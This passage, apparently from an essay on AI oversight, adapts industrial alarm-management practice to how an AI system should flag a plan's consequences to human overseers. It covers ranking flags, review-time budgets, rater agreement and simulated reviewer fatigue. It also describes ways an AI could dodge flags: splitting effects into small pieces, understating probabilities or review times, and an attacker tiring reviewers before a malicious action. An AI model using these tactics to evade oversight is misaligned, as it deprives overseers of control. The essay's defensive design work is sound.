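The helpline forecast comes closest to needing a flag. If the switch fell in the week when the council sends out its annual benefit letters, the same forecast would deserve one, because the helpline would already be busy and the head of benefits might sensibly choose another date. The council therefore can't draw up a permanent list of subjects that never need a flag. Alarm designers have a similar problem, because the importance of a signal depends on what the plant is doing. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate explains that an emergency shutdown sets off many alarms for stopped pumps and low pressures. Operators expect these alarms and don't need them, but they do need to know if a valve has failed to close.

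Suppose the test gives these results for the whole list. Twenty-seven consequences give nobody a reason to change the plan. Nine, including the three in the table, are for other departments to handle. Four would need a response within minutes, and the head of benefits could not act that quickly. For instance, the new system might pay some households twice, and software would have to stop the payment run before the bank released the money. The remaining 20 consequences get flags.

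These results also show that only consequences that fail the first condition can safely be left in the record. If a consequence matters but the overseer lacks the knowledge or authority to deal with it, someone else has to receive it. If it matters but leaves too little time to act, the plan needs an automatic safeguard, and if nobody can build one, the plan has to change. An AI that only filed the risk of double payments in the record would follow the test as written but leave the council unprotected.

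### Hard cases

The plan's largest effect is that a new system will pay 40,000 households, so it would come first in the list sorted by size that Yudkowsky proposed. But the head of benefits asked for this effect, and reading it again won't change any decision. It belongs in a sentence at the top of the report that states the plan's goal.

The exemption should cover only what the overseer asked for, so the head of benefits should still compare that sentence with the original request. If the AI also plans to move the records of 6,000 people who no longer receive benefits, the effect is larger than the council intended and deserves a flag. Side effects of an intended effect may also deserve a flag. In Arbital's example of an AI that cures cancer, hospitals lose income because patients get well. A person who orders the cure has not also decided what should happen to the hospitals.

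Small effects that add up are harder to catch. Suppose the 600 late payments involve 15 banks with 40 households each, and the AI lists each bank separately. The council has about 40 late payments in a normal month anyway, so none of the 15 entries looks worth a decision. Together they come to

$$15 \times 40 = 600$$

late payments, or 15 times the normal number. The AI should therefore add up effects that have the same cause or fall on the same people before it applies the test. Otherwise it could avoid a flag just by dividing an effect into small enough pieces.

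Effects can also add up across plans. If ten plans in a year each give one more supplier access to residents' addresses, each report may describe a minor change, and no overseer of a single plan will see the total. The council can find it only if it keeps the records of all its plans together and has a person or software check them regularly for such totals.

Sometimes the AI doesn't know how large an effect will be. For example, some households have their benefits paid into a relative's account, and the new system may reject these payments. The AI cannot tell from the old records how many such households exist, and estimates between zero and 2,000. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's rule for alarms is that a system must not suppress an alarm if the decision to do so depends on a signal that nobody can trust. By the same reasoning, the AI should not put an effect in the record instead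 of flagging it just because it guesses that the effect is small.

An uncertain effect should be flagged only if the decision would change within the plausible range of estimates. An AI is uncertain about nearly everything, so flagging every uncertain effect would bring the council back to 60 flags. If even the highest estimate would make no difference to the head of benefits, the effect can go into the record instead. Here, the decision would be different for 2,000 households than for none, so the effect should be flagged.

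The most useful option to offer is often a way of finding out. For example, the AI could propose importing 500 randomly chosen records into the new system as a trial. If none of the 500 fails, the council can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below

$$\frac{3}{500} = 0.6\%$$

which is 240 of the 40,000 households. If the AI could run the trial harmlessly by itself, it should do so before submitting the report. This trial would send real people's bank details to the new supplier, so the head of benefits has to approve it.

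The remaining case is a severe effect that the overseer cannot evaluate. Suppose the new supplier keeps the keys to its encrypted records in another country, and the head of benefits doesn't know whether that is secure or even legal. The second condition rules out flagging this for the head of benefits, but nobody would want it to end up in the record.

When control room operators can't respond to a warning, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate would have it sent to the staff who can. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) covers messages to people other than the operator. The council's data protection officer should therefore receive the flag. The head of benefits might approve the plan before the officer has looked at it, so the AI must wait for both of them.

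If nobody at the council can judge the risk, the flag should say so plainly, because the head of benefits can still reasonably refuse a plan that nobody understands. The flag can offer a choice between paying an outside specialist, using a supplier that keeps its keys at home, and dropping the plan. If an AI knows far more than its overseers, flags of this kind could become the most common. Better selection of what to flag would not help much then, and the organisation would have to restrict the AI to plans that people can judge.

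### Whether the test removes needed context

An overseer may need to read about the whole plan to understand it, including the parts that require no decision. The forecast of extra helpline calls, for example, needs no flag, but together with the late payments it suggests that some callers will have no money for three days. An overseer who sees only 20 separate decisions could make each of them sensibly and still misjudge the plan. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes a similar difficulty in the process industries, where companies struggle to reduce alarms while keeping operators aware of the state of the plant.

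Part of the answer is to put context where the overseer needs it. The flag about late payments should mention the forecast of extra helpline calls, because the calls bear on whether to postpone the switch. The forecast then doesn't need its own flag. Sixty flags might not help the head of benefits understand the plan better, since a reader short of time would probably skim the important ones along with the rest.

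The searchable record is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people search only for what they already suspect. If the AI wrongly puts a consequence in the record instead of flagging it, the consequence could go unnoticed, as the stuck gauge at Buncefield did.

The report should therefore show a few entries from the record without waiting for a search. Suppose that 4 of the council's 40 unflagged consequences should have been flags, and that each report displays 5 of the 40, chosen at random by software outside the AI's control. The chance that at least one of the four mistakes appears is

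$$1 - \frac{\binom{36}{5}}{\binom{40}{5}} \approx 43\%$$

If the AI makes mistakes at the same rate in every plan, the chance that at least one appears in a sample rises to about 94% over five plans, but the reader still has to recognise it. Reading the sample also takes time, so the council might give it to a colleague of the head of benefits. That colleague could turn any wrongly filed entry back into a flag before the plan starts.

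## How to rank flags

The council's report now has 20 flags. If the head of benefits has only twenty minutes to read it before a meeting, the order of the flags may determine which ones get any attention. Engineers likewise give each alarm a priority in advance, so that an operator facing several at once can see where to begin.

### Severity and time

In EEMUA's *Alarm Priority*, a glossary entry, priority is the ranking of alarms by severity and response time. Emerson's *Alarm Rationalization* (2019), a guide from a maker of control systems, explains how a review team applies this. The team looks up the severity of the direct consequence in a table that covers safety, environmental damage and cost. It then estimates how long the operator has before nobody can prevent the consequence, and reads the priority off a matrix. This small matrix is invented, but the first two time bands are Emerson's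 examples:

| If nobody acts | Under 5 minutes left | 5 to 15 minutes left | Over 15 minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or a large spill | High | High | Medium |
| Lost production | Medium | Low | Low |

A spill an hour away has the same priority here as a production loss three minutes away. That is reasonable because an operator can deal with the production problem first and still have most of an hour for the spill. Severity includes only harm that corrective action can still prevent. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate ranks alarms this way, so damage that has already happened doesn't raise an alarm's priority.

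Because the AI waits for an answer to its consequence report, none of the 20 flags gets worse while the head of benefits thinks about another one. A few have their own deadlines, such as the one for extending the old supplier's copy of the records. For the rest, the overseer's time is scarce, so how long a flag takes to judge matters more than how soon the harm would happen.

### Why most alarms should have a low priority

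A high priority is useful only if few alarms have it. Guides recommend that about 5% of alarms be high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. With this split, an operator who faces a hundred alarms during a disturbance can start with about five of them. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate bases these figures on a rule of thumb that alarms at each level should occur about a fifth as often as those one level below. Exactly a fifth would give 3%, 16% and 81%, so the recommended figures are rounded.

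The proportions come from experience, and nobody seems to have derived them from experiments. *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (VanCamp, 2016) calls them conventional wisdom. VanCamp, an Emerson employee and voting member of ISA's alarm committee, also says that the published performance targets rest largely on what member companies had found practical, and that validating them will take more research on operators.

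Real plants are far from these targets. The Energy Institute gives typical figures of 35% high, 40% medium and 25% low. It lists the same numbers for oil and gas, petrochemicals, power and other industries, so they are probably a rough estimate rather than four separate counts. In an undergraduate dissertation, *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, Guy (2016) analysed company alarm records and found high-priority alarms at five to six times the recommended share, which would be 25% to 30% if that share is 5%. Milford Haven's 87% was far higher still, but it is a share of the alarms that engineers had set up, while the targets apply to alarms that sound.

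VanCamp describes several ways this happens. Some companies never review the priorities and leave them at the default value. Others use the levels to label alarms by subject, such as product quality or the environment. A review team can also imagine too long a chain of events, in which the operator's response fails, then the protective system fails, then somebody makes another mistake. By this reasoning, nearly every alarm could end in disaster. An AI could do the same with a late benefit payment, which might lead to unpaid rent, an eviction and a lawsuit.

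A consequence report still has to count the loss of a safeguard, so the AI needs a limit on how many further failures to consider when it assesses a flag's severity. One further failure is a sensible limit, as an example from BP suggests. When an object blocks the beam of a gas detector, BP's record gives the alarm a high priority, although a blocked detector hurts nobody unless gas also leaks. The loss of the council's old records likewise does harm only if one more thing fails.

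### How medical alarms differ

Hospital equipment such as heart monitors and ventilators has its own alarm standard, IEC 60601-1-8. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2012), an amendment to that standard, contains this matrix, here in slightly simpler words:

| If nobody responds | Immediate harm | Prompt harm | Delayed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
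| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

"Immediate" harm usually develops too fast for a person to correct the problem by hand, while "prompt" harm usually leaves enough time. Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, which reproduces the reasoning behind the standard, gives a stopped heart as an example of an immediate problem, abnormal blood pressure as a prompt one, and a failed feeding pump as a delayed one.

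So the matrix gives the highest priority to some alarms that usually come too late, which Rockwell Automation's scheme for industrial plants would not allow. IEC also calls for automatic protection where practicable, but only against harm that the equipment itself causes. If a patient's heart stops because of illness, somebody still has to respond, even with little hope of success. AI plans need no such exception for late alarms, because software can hold back the AI's action.

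The top row matters more for ranking plans because a threat of death or irreversible injury never falls below medium priority, however slowly it develops. A reversible injury can fall to low.

IEC's later amendment, *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), describes how staff should respond to each alarm priority. A high-priority alarm should interrupt their current work, a medium one should make them rearrange it, and a low one should affect what they plan to do next. If staff could safely have left a high-priority alarm until later, IEC classes it as "clinically nonactionable", which it considers bad for patient safety. According to Har-El, manufacturers should generally choose the lowest priority that the risk analysis allows, and many types of equipment need no high-priority alarms. Many AI plans probably need no high-priority flags either.

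### What a minute of review is worth

Neither matrix includes the probability of harm. Emerson considers it "generally a waste of time to ponder the probability of an alarm", and tells teams to accept that the alarm can happen. This works for alarms, which report something that a sensor has already detected, but some of the forecasts in flags are far more likely than others to turn out badly. If the head of benefits has limited time, it should go where checking is likely to prevent the most harm:

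$$\text{value of review per minute} = \frac{p \times d \times L}{t}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the consequence is unacceptable, $d$ is the chance that review catches the problem if there is one, $L$ is the loss the council then avoids, and $t$ is the review time in minutes. The expected loss if nobody checks is $p \times L$. Multiplying by $d$ gives the part of that loss a check should prevent.

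Suppose that deleting the old database has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unacceptable, because the new copy turns out to be faulty after the old one has gone. Rebuilding the records of 40,000 households and paying for the errors would cost £10 million. A proper check takes ten minutes and has an 80% chance of revealing the problem:

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.8 \times £10{,}000{,}000}{10} = £800 \text{ a minute}$$

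The 600 late payments are certain to happen. What the AI doesn't know is whether they are acceptable, since they could arrive after rents are due. Suppose the chance that they are unacceptable is 10%, the loss would be £400,000 in emergency payments, extra staff and harm to the households, and a check takes four minutes with the same 80% chance of success:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8 \times £400{,}000}{4} = £8{,}000 \text{ a minute}$$

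The possible loss from the deletion is 25 times as large as the loss from the late payments, but a minute spent on the late payments is worth ten times as much as a minute spent on the deletion. A list sorted by size of impact would put the deletion first. On these figures, if the head of benefits had only ten minutes, that order would waste them.

The value also depends on who reads the flag. For the flag about encryption keys kept abroad, $d$ is close to zero for the head of benefits but may be high for the data protection officer.

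Improving a flag can also raise its value per minute of review. The AI could put the 60-day extension into the plan and ask for approval of its cost, instead of describing the deletion and leaving the head of benefits to look for a remedy. If that cut the review from ten minutes to two, the flag's value would rise from £800 to £4,000 a minute. The council should subtract the cost of any remedy from $L$, because preventing a loss with a £2,000 extension saves the loss minus £2,000. It should also allow for reviewers sometimes stopping a plan for no good reason, which the formula leaves out.

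This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, but there is little evidence on how well it ranks flags in practice. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) proposes a similar approach as future work, in which software would refer an AI agent's action to a person based on the expected benefit of review and the person's remaining attention, rather than risk alone. Turan has not yet built or tested it.

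### Whether irreversible losses need a reserved place

The least reliable number in the calculation is the 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the records. If the true chance were 1 in 100, checking the deletion would be worth £8,000 a minute, as much as checking the late payments. The council would need about 3,000 similar migrations without such a loss to show from experience that the chance is below 1 in 1,000, by the same rule as for the trial import of 500 records, and it won't have that many. A 10% chance is much easier to check, since a few dozen earlier payment delays would reveal a large error.

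One remedy is to include the chance that the AI is wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that its estimate of 1 in 1,000 is right, and a 10% chance that it has misunderstood the new system and the true figure is 1 in 20. The average is

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.0059$$

and the value of review rises to £4,720 a minute. About 85% of that comes from the possibility that the AI has made a mistake. The formula still works, but the ranking now depends mostly on a guess about the AI's reliability.

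Mistakes about reversible harm are also easier to correct. If the AI underestimates the trouble from late payments, the council will hear about it within days, send emergency payments and use a better estimate next time. But the council may learn that the AI underestimated the risk of deletion only when the records are gone, so the probabilities that most need correcting get the least feedback.

These are good reasons to reserve a place at the top of the report for severe irreversible losses, however the formula ranks them. Alarm design has precedents for this. *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle*, a page from the engineering consultancy E2G, says a company may have a rule that gives the highest priority to every alarm about immediate danger to life or health. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate wants safety-related alarms always visible in fixed positions,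 so that a flood of other alarms can't push them off the screen. It also allows an extra priority level for safety-critical alarms.

A reserved place has a cost. Suppose the head of benefits checks the deletion first and has to leave after ten minutes. On the AI's figures, the council avoids £8,000 in expected losses but misses the £32,000 it would have gained by checking the late payments. If there is time for most of the report, though, the ten minutes come from the least valuable flags at the bottom. If those are worth £200 a minute, the council gives up £2,000 to gain £8,000. The reserved place is expensive only when the overseer has a few minutes for the whole plan, and nobody should approve a plan with an irreversible £10 million risk that quickly.

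A more serious objection is that the top of the report could fill up. Almost any action could contribute to some irreversible disaster, if only with a tiny probability. Turan's results show what can happen when a system gives rare disasters a very large weight. Turan assigned a cost of 50 to letting an agent take an action that the software should have blocked, and a cost of 1 to stopping a safe action for human review. If an action is either safe or disastrous, and asking a person costs 1 in both cases, then asking is cheaper whenever

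$$50p > 1$$

which means whenever the chance of disaster is above 2%. On Turan's 125 deliberately difficult actions, the cheapest policy was to ask about almost everything. Turan points out that a smaller ratio would change this result. A £10 million loss set against a few minutes of someone's time gives a much larger ratio than 50 to 1.

The reserved place is still worth having if the council restricts what can go there. A loss should qualify only if nobody can undo it and it exceeds an amount the council has set in advance, say £5 million. The AI should also have to show that at most one further failure would cause the harm, and offer an option that would prevent it. The deletion qualifies, but the formula should still rank the new supplier's access to bank details. Although nobody can recall leaked details, the banks could issue new account numbers and keep the loss well below £5 million.

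None of these conditions uses the AI's estimate of $p$, so the AI can't move the deletion down the list by giving it a low probability. Software can check some of them independently, such as whether a plan removes the last copy of a database. If several losses in one plan qualify, all of them should go at the top, and the overseer should ask the AI to divide the plan into stages that people can approve separately. If none qualifies, the top place should stay empty.

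For the council, the deletion is then the only high-priority flag. The three medium-priority flags are the late payments, the access to bank details and the uncertain number of payments into relatives' accounts. The other 16 are low priority, which means the head of benefits still has to decide on them, but later.

This comes to exactly 5%, 15% and 80%, but the AI should not have to match those figures in each report. A fixed quota would force it to mark one flag as high priority in a harmless plan, and to give the second of two real dangers a lower priority in a bad one. The proportions are more useful as a check across many reports. Under VanCamp's sample limits, action is needed when more than 15% of alarms are high priority or fewer than 50% are low. A second high-priority flag in a report with 20 flags would raise the share to 10%, which is still below the 15% limit.

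### How far people agree

The calculations so far use one number for how bad a late payment is and one for how likely it is to be unacceptable. Two competent people might choose quite different numbers. The IEC medical standard avoids this problem by assuming that experts agree. It calls an alarm "clinically actionable" if a panel of experts would agree that someone has to act on it within the time its priority implies.

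Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, tested whether operators agree about alarms, using a questionnaire that EEMUA's guide has recommended for this purpose since 1999. Operators put each alarm into one of five groups: required action, required a check, worth noting, of little use, or a nuisance. The participants were qualified operators from one British plant, all with at least three years' experience, and they rated the alarms during simulator exercises of about 90 minutes. Everyone in an exercise saw the same faults and the same alarms in the same order. Alarms came at an ordinary rate of two to four every ten minutes, so overload can't explain the results.

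The measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement among the raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement to expect by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Thirteen operators who rated 28 alarms in one exercise reached 0.175, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.25. Six operators who rated 23 alarms in another reached 0.196, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.31. In other words, they disagreed about 80% as much as if they had rated the alarms at random. Researchers usually want at least 0.80, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

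The individual ratings are more informative than the average. All 13 operators said that one alarm required action, but they disagreed about another, which two rated as requiring action, three as needing a check, three as worth noting and five as of little use. People may therefore agree on a few clear cases and differ widely on the rest. If so, a report with one high-priority flag would work better than an exact ranking from 1 to 20.

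Some of the disagreement probably comes from the questionnaire. Atkinson notes that its groups overlap, because an operator who acts on an alarm has also checked and noted it. The operators weren't trained to use the form and had to fill it in while running the simulated plant. The questionnaire also measures an alarm's usefulness, which is not quite the same as its urgency. But the study shows that one operator's opinion is a poor reason to remove an alarm. If the head of benefits marks a flag as useless, the AI should not simply rank similar flags lower in the next report.

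Turan measured how much three language-model personas agreed about the actions of AI agents, such as installing a software package or deleting files. The personas were instructed to be cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance, respectively, and each labelled the same 125 actions as safe, in need of approval, or blocked. Their Fleiss' kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.52. The cautious and compliance personas agreed fairly well, scoring 0.71, but the cautious and pragmatic ones scored only 0.42. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one.

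This is weak evidence about people, because the instructions gave the personas different attitudes to risk. The 0.52 also does not show that they agreed more than Atkinson's operators, since the tasks, categories and measures were all different. But the study does illustrate how reviewers may understand an action equally well and still disagree about how much risk to accept.

Disagreements about facts and disagreements about values need different treatment. The AI can propose a test when two people give different probabilities that the new copy is faulty, but a test won't settle how bad it is for a poor household to wait three days for money. The council has to decide that, and if the AI puts a single figure for $L$ into the formula, it makes the decision for them.

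Sometimes a disputed number doesn't change the order of the flags. Suppose a welfare adviser puts the loss from late payments at £1 million and a finance officer puts it at £100,000. Reviewing the late payments is then worth £20,000 or £2,000 a minute, both above the £800 for the deletion. But if the chance of losing the records is 1 in 100, checking the deletion is worth £8,000 a minute, which falls between the two estimates, so the adviser and the officer would rank the flags differently. The AI can run this comparison for every pair of flags and tell the overseer where the order depends on a disputed number. Otherwise, three broad levels are enough, because nobody has estimates precise enough to put the 16 low-priority flags in an exact order.

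Shared definitions should help. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, on labelling intensive-care alarms, doesn't count assessing a patient as a response, while IEC does. Two careful raters using these different definitions would disagree about many alarms. According to ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status*, the chemical company Solvay matched its alarm priorities to the risk scales it already used across the company, so that different teams would judge consequences in the same way. The council could do the same with worked examples of a £10,000, a £400,000 and a £10 million loss.

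A common scale matters even more if the council uses several AI systems. *Reducing medical device alarms by an order of magnitude* notes that a red alarm for low blood pressure may not mean the same danger to the patient as one for a stopped heart. Similarly, a "high" from the AI that manages road repairs may not mean the same as a "high" in the benefits report, so an overseer who handles both would be wrong to compare them directly.

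It would be a mistake to settle disagreements by always taking the highest priority that anyone suggests. If three reviewers each mark 5% of flags as high, and choose them independently, the share that at least one of them marks is

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

or nearly three times the target. Instead, the council could have a few people rate a sample of old flags separately and then discuss the ones on which they differ most. If they still disagree after that, the flag should give both views and the reason for each, because the head of benefits may be approving a risk that a colleague would refuse.

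## How many flags a person can handle, and how to limit them

The ranking shows the head of benefits where to start, but 20 flags may still be too many. Alarm standards set numerical limits for control rooms, and a few experiments have tested how people perform near and beyond those limits.

### The limits in the alarm standards

In steady operation, an operator should receive about one alarm every ten minutes, and under the ISA and IEC standards, two is the most that anyone can manage in the long run. During an upset, the limit is ten alarms in ten minutes, which is also the threshold for an alarm flood. EEMUA's guide is a little looser about upsets. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the guide describes fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes as manageable and more than 20 as hard to cope with.

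According to the IChemE Safety Centre, the target is one alarm per ten minutes because an operator needs about that long to evaluate the situation, correct it and see the process start to recover. The limit for upsets, ten alarms in ten minutes, can't have the same basis, because handling ten alarms this way would take 100 minutes. Hollifield, in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, thinks operators can possibly handle that rate for a short time, but only if the alarms are simple.

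These numbers, too, come more from judgement than measurement. David Strobhar, a human factors engineer, says in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010) that EEMUA's targets were generally consensus estimates and that ISA essentially reused them.

Many workplaces exceed the limits. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) analysed engine-room alarms from 11 ships chosen for their good safety performance. Every ship had more than ten alarms in its worst ten minutes, with peaks ranging from 21 to 4,691.

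They also asked 65 officers how often a large fault forced them to accept alarms without time to read and understand them. Of the engine-room officers, 38% said always and another 15% said mostly. One engineer said that two people had to stop all other work to acknowledge alarms, mainly to end the noise so that they could think. An overseer in a hurry can also click through 20 flags without reading them, and the council's records would then wrongly show that someone had considered all 20.

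### The Louisiana State University experiments

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of process companies and control-system makers, paid for two studies at Louisiana State University to test whether the limits were right. Uhack (2010), in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, tested 39 student volunteers on a simulated oil pipeline after they had learned to use the simulator. Each student faced one, two, five, ten and 20 alarms in separate ten-minute periods. They completed each rate twice, once with the alarms listed in order of arrival and once with them grouped by priority.

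Response times were about the same at every rate up to ten alarms, but much longer at 20. Automation World reports that at 20, students performed about 40% better with alarms grouped by priority than with the chronological list. Uhack tested no rates between ten and 20, so the students' limit could be anywhere in that range. The journal version of the study, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015), recommends at most one alarm a minute, the highest tested rate at which the students didn't slow down.

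The students worked for only ten minutes at a time, and a third of their alarms were high priority. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011), the second study, corrected both problems. It tested 25 pipeline and refinery operators for an hour at a time, at rates of 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. The alarms followed the recommended priority split, with only 5% high priority.

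The professionals took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest. At 30 alarms, unanswered ones began to queue. The arithmetic shows why:

$$30 \times 26\ \text{seconds} = 780\ \text{seconds}$$

The alarms arriving every ten minutes required 780 seconds of work, but operators had only 600 seconds to do it. If they handled alarms one at a time, they would fall behind by about seven alarms every ten minutes, or 42 an hour. They can do some of the work in parallel, so the real backlog may have been smaller. At 25 alarms every ten minutes, they could keep up as long as each took no more than 24 seconds.

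The operators kept their response times for high- and medium-priority alarms roughly steady by spending less time on low-priority ones. Grouping by priority helped them less than it had helped the students, and the difference was not statistically significant. Chemical Processing suggests that the operators had too few high-priority alarms for grouping to matter. They had one or two high-priority alarms even at 30 alarms, while the students had about three at ten. Buddaraju tested the rate of 30 only with the grouped display, so the study can't show how the operators would have coped with a chronological list at that rate.

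When the professionals took part of the students' test, they were no faster than the students with 10 alarms but about twice as fast with 20. The council therefore can't tell from a few short reports whether somebody could handle a long one.

These results suggest that the standards' limits are cautious, at least for trained people who, like the participants, only have to deal with alarms. Operators also monitor the plant, talk to colleagues and fill in records. The alarm rate at the Milford Haven refinery was far higher than any in the studies. At 26 seconds per alarm, its two operators could have handled about 49 of the 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes.

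### Whether irrelevant items do harm

If a plant removes half its alarms, all of them irrelevant, a larger share of the remaining alarms matters, and alarms arrive half as often. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two effects.

Forty-five people, none of them control-room staff, took part in nine groups of five. Messages from a real power station scrolled down a screen, and participants sorted each one by clicking one of four buttons for target messages or a fifth for everything else. When they had time, they also judged whether pairs of rotated shapes matched. Depending on the group, the targets made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages, and a new message appeared every one, four or eight seconds.

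Participants were worse at detecting targets when messages came every second than when they came every four or eight seconds. The four-second and eight-second conditions did not differ significantly. The share of irrelevant messages had no significant effect at any speed.

Taken at face value, this means that removing irrelevant flags helps because it leaves more time for the others. If the council halved both the number of flags and the time for reading them, the head of benefits would be no better at noticing the important ones.

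This is weak evidence that irrelevant flags are harmless, though. Groups of five are too small to rule out a moderate effect, and at least 90% of the messages were irrelevant in every case. The participants also knew exactly which messages to look for. The study lasted only one session, so it doesn't measure how months of irrelevant flags would affect an overseer's attention.

Removing alarms can also have drawbacks. Stanton and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a new system cut the number of alarms by 80% and colour-coded the rest. Operators using it took longer to bring the plant under control. The experimenters thought this might reflect better diagnosis, since the operators also took more control actions, but Stanton and colleagues suspect that the missing alarms had contained useful information. This is another reason to keep the council's 40 unflagged consequences in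 a searchable record.

### A budget in minutes

Stanton's participants did as well with 150 messages in ten minutes as with 75, while the professionals in Louisiana fell behind at 30 alarms. The main reason is probably that matching a message to a list takes much less work than correcting a fault in a pipeline. A limit on the number of items makes sense only if the items need similar amounts of work.

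Hollifield gives the example of a tank with three pipes leading in and three leading out. If the level is too high, any of the six flows could be wrong, alone or in combination with others, which makes

$$2^6 - 1 = 63$$

possible explanations. An operator might manage only a few such alarms in an hour. If the alarm is for a stopped pump, the operator restarts it or starts the spare, and can handle several of these in ten minutes.

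Many flags in a consequence report are more like the tank. To judge the 600 late payments, the head of benefits has to spend minutes finding out when rents are due, what emergency payments would cost and whether a later switch is possible. But the AI waits for an answer, so the overseer can take the flags at any pace, and the total time available limits how many they can handle.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output in fields where mistakes are expensive, sets the same limit as the overload formula for control rooms, with one review time for every item. Because flags of different priority need different amounts of time, a consequence report needs a sum instead:

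$$\sum_i n_i\,t_i \le B$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of flags at priority level $i$, $t_i$ is the number of minutes each one takes, and $B$ is the review budget, the overseer's time for judging flags in a given period. Suppose a high-priority flag takes ten minutes, a medium one four and a low one one. The council's report then needs

$$(1 \times 10) + (3 \times 4) + (16 \times 1) = 38 \text{ minutes}$$

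The four high and medium flags alone take 22 minutes, so the head of benefits could not finish them in the 20 minutes before a meeting. The available time would cover about 53% of the work (20/38). *Flow-by-Flow* points out that when this ratio falls below one, reviewers either skip some items or examine each less thoroughly, and catch fewer errors either way.

A simple cap of 20 flags wouldn't account for review time, which would be 20 minutes for 20 low-priority flags and 200 minutes for 20 high-priority ones. An AI could also meet the cap by packing several decisions into one flag.

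The minutes in this example are assumptions, and the council should replace them with times measured in a few careful reviews. One minute is at least plausible for a low-priority flag, since people in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 33 seconds to judge a single action from a statement of its consequences. The AI should not supply the times, because it could then make any report fit the time budget by claiming that its flags are quick to read.

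The council also needs some slack, since half of all reviews will take longer than a typical one. Suppose the time for each flag varies independently, with a standard deviation of half its average. The standard deviation for the whole report is then

$$\sqrt{1 \times 5^2 + 3 \times 2^2 + 16 \times 0.5^2} \approx 6.4 \text{ minutes}$$

To have about a 90% chance of finishing, the head of benefits should set aside 46 minutes instead of 38. If the plan is unfamiliar, all the flags may take longer than usual, and then even 46 minutes won't be enough.

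The budget should cover a short period, such as a day. Hollifield describes a week in which an operator received just under one alarm per ten minutes on average, well within the target. But 118 of the alarms came in one 40-minute burst and 134 in a 30-minute burst. The operator probably missed 182 of these, counting every alarm beyond ten in ten minutes. Similarly, an overseer with three hours a week for flags could stay within a weekly budget and still get all three hours' worth on Monday morning.

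### When more review makes things worse

The budget treats the last minute of a long review as if it were as good as the first. Turan modelled what happens if reviewers get worse as they go on. In this model, the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action is

$$r = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \text{load} - C)\big)$$

where the load is the number of actions the reviewer has had to judge so far, and $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. By the 45th,

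$$r = 1 - 0.02 \times (45 - 25) = 0.6$$

and from the 65th onwards the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five.

Turan applied this to the same 125 agent actions as before, 83 of which needed approval or blocking and so counted as dangerous. Software gave each action a risk score, sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer and allowed the rest. Turan then varied the threshold to find the safest share to send:

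| Capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, a reviewer who sees all 125 actions lets through 57% of the dangerous ones. If the reviewer sees only 80 actions (64%), 42% of the dangerous ones get through. The reviewer's average reliability is about 65% with 80 actions, compared with 48% with all 125. In this case, the higher reliability more than makes up for the dangerous actions that the software allows without review.

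The gain depends on the software leaving out mostly safe actions. If the dangerous ones are spread evenly through the queue, then by Turan's formula an overseer who reviews all 125 actions would miss about 52% of the dangerous ones. If the software instead chose 80 actions at random for review and allowed the rest, about 59% of the dangerous ones would get through.

Capacity also matters more than the threshold here. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who sees everything lets through 39%, slightly better than the best result for a capacity of 25.

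An attacker could tire a reviewer with routine actions before attempting a malicious one. In Turan's simulation, the attacker submits 50 routine actions first. If the software refers 88% of routine actions to a person, the reviewer has seen 44 by the time the malicious one arrives and has roughly a 40% chance of approving it. If the software refers only 26%, the reviewer has seen 13 and is still fully alert.

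All of this follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed, with a capacity, rate of decline and floor of 0.2 that did not come from any study of real reviewers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which Turan builds on, also simulates its reviewers but uses a different curve, in which performance improves during a warm-up before it declines. Neither model includes recovery after a break. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is not true of real reviewers. If people tire more slowly than Turan assumes, reviewing everything could be the safest choice.

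The council therefore shouldn't adopt 25 as a limit, though a little evidence supports the general idea of limiting flags. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which sending people only selected cases, rather than all of them, improved detection of real problems by about 15% at the same 1% false-alarm rate.

### What to do with the excess

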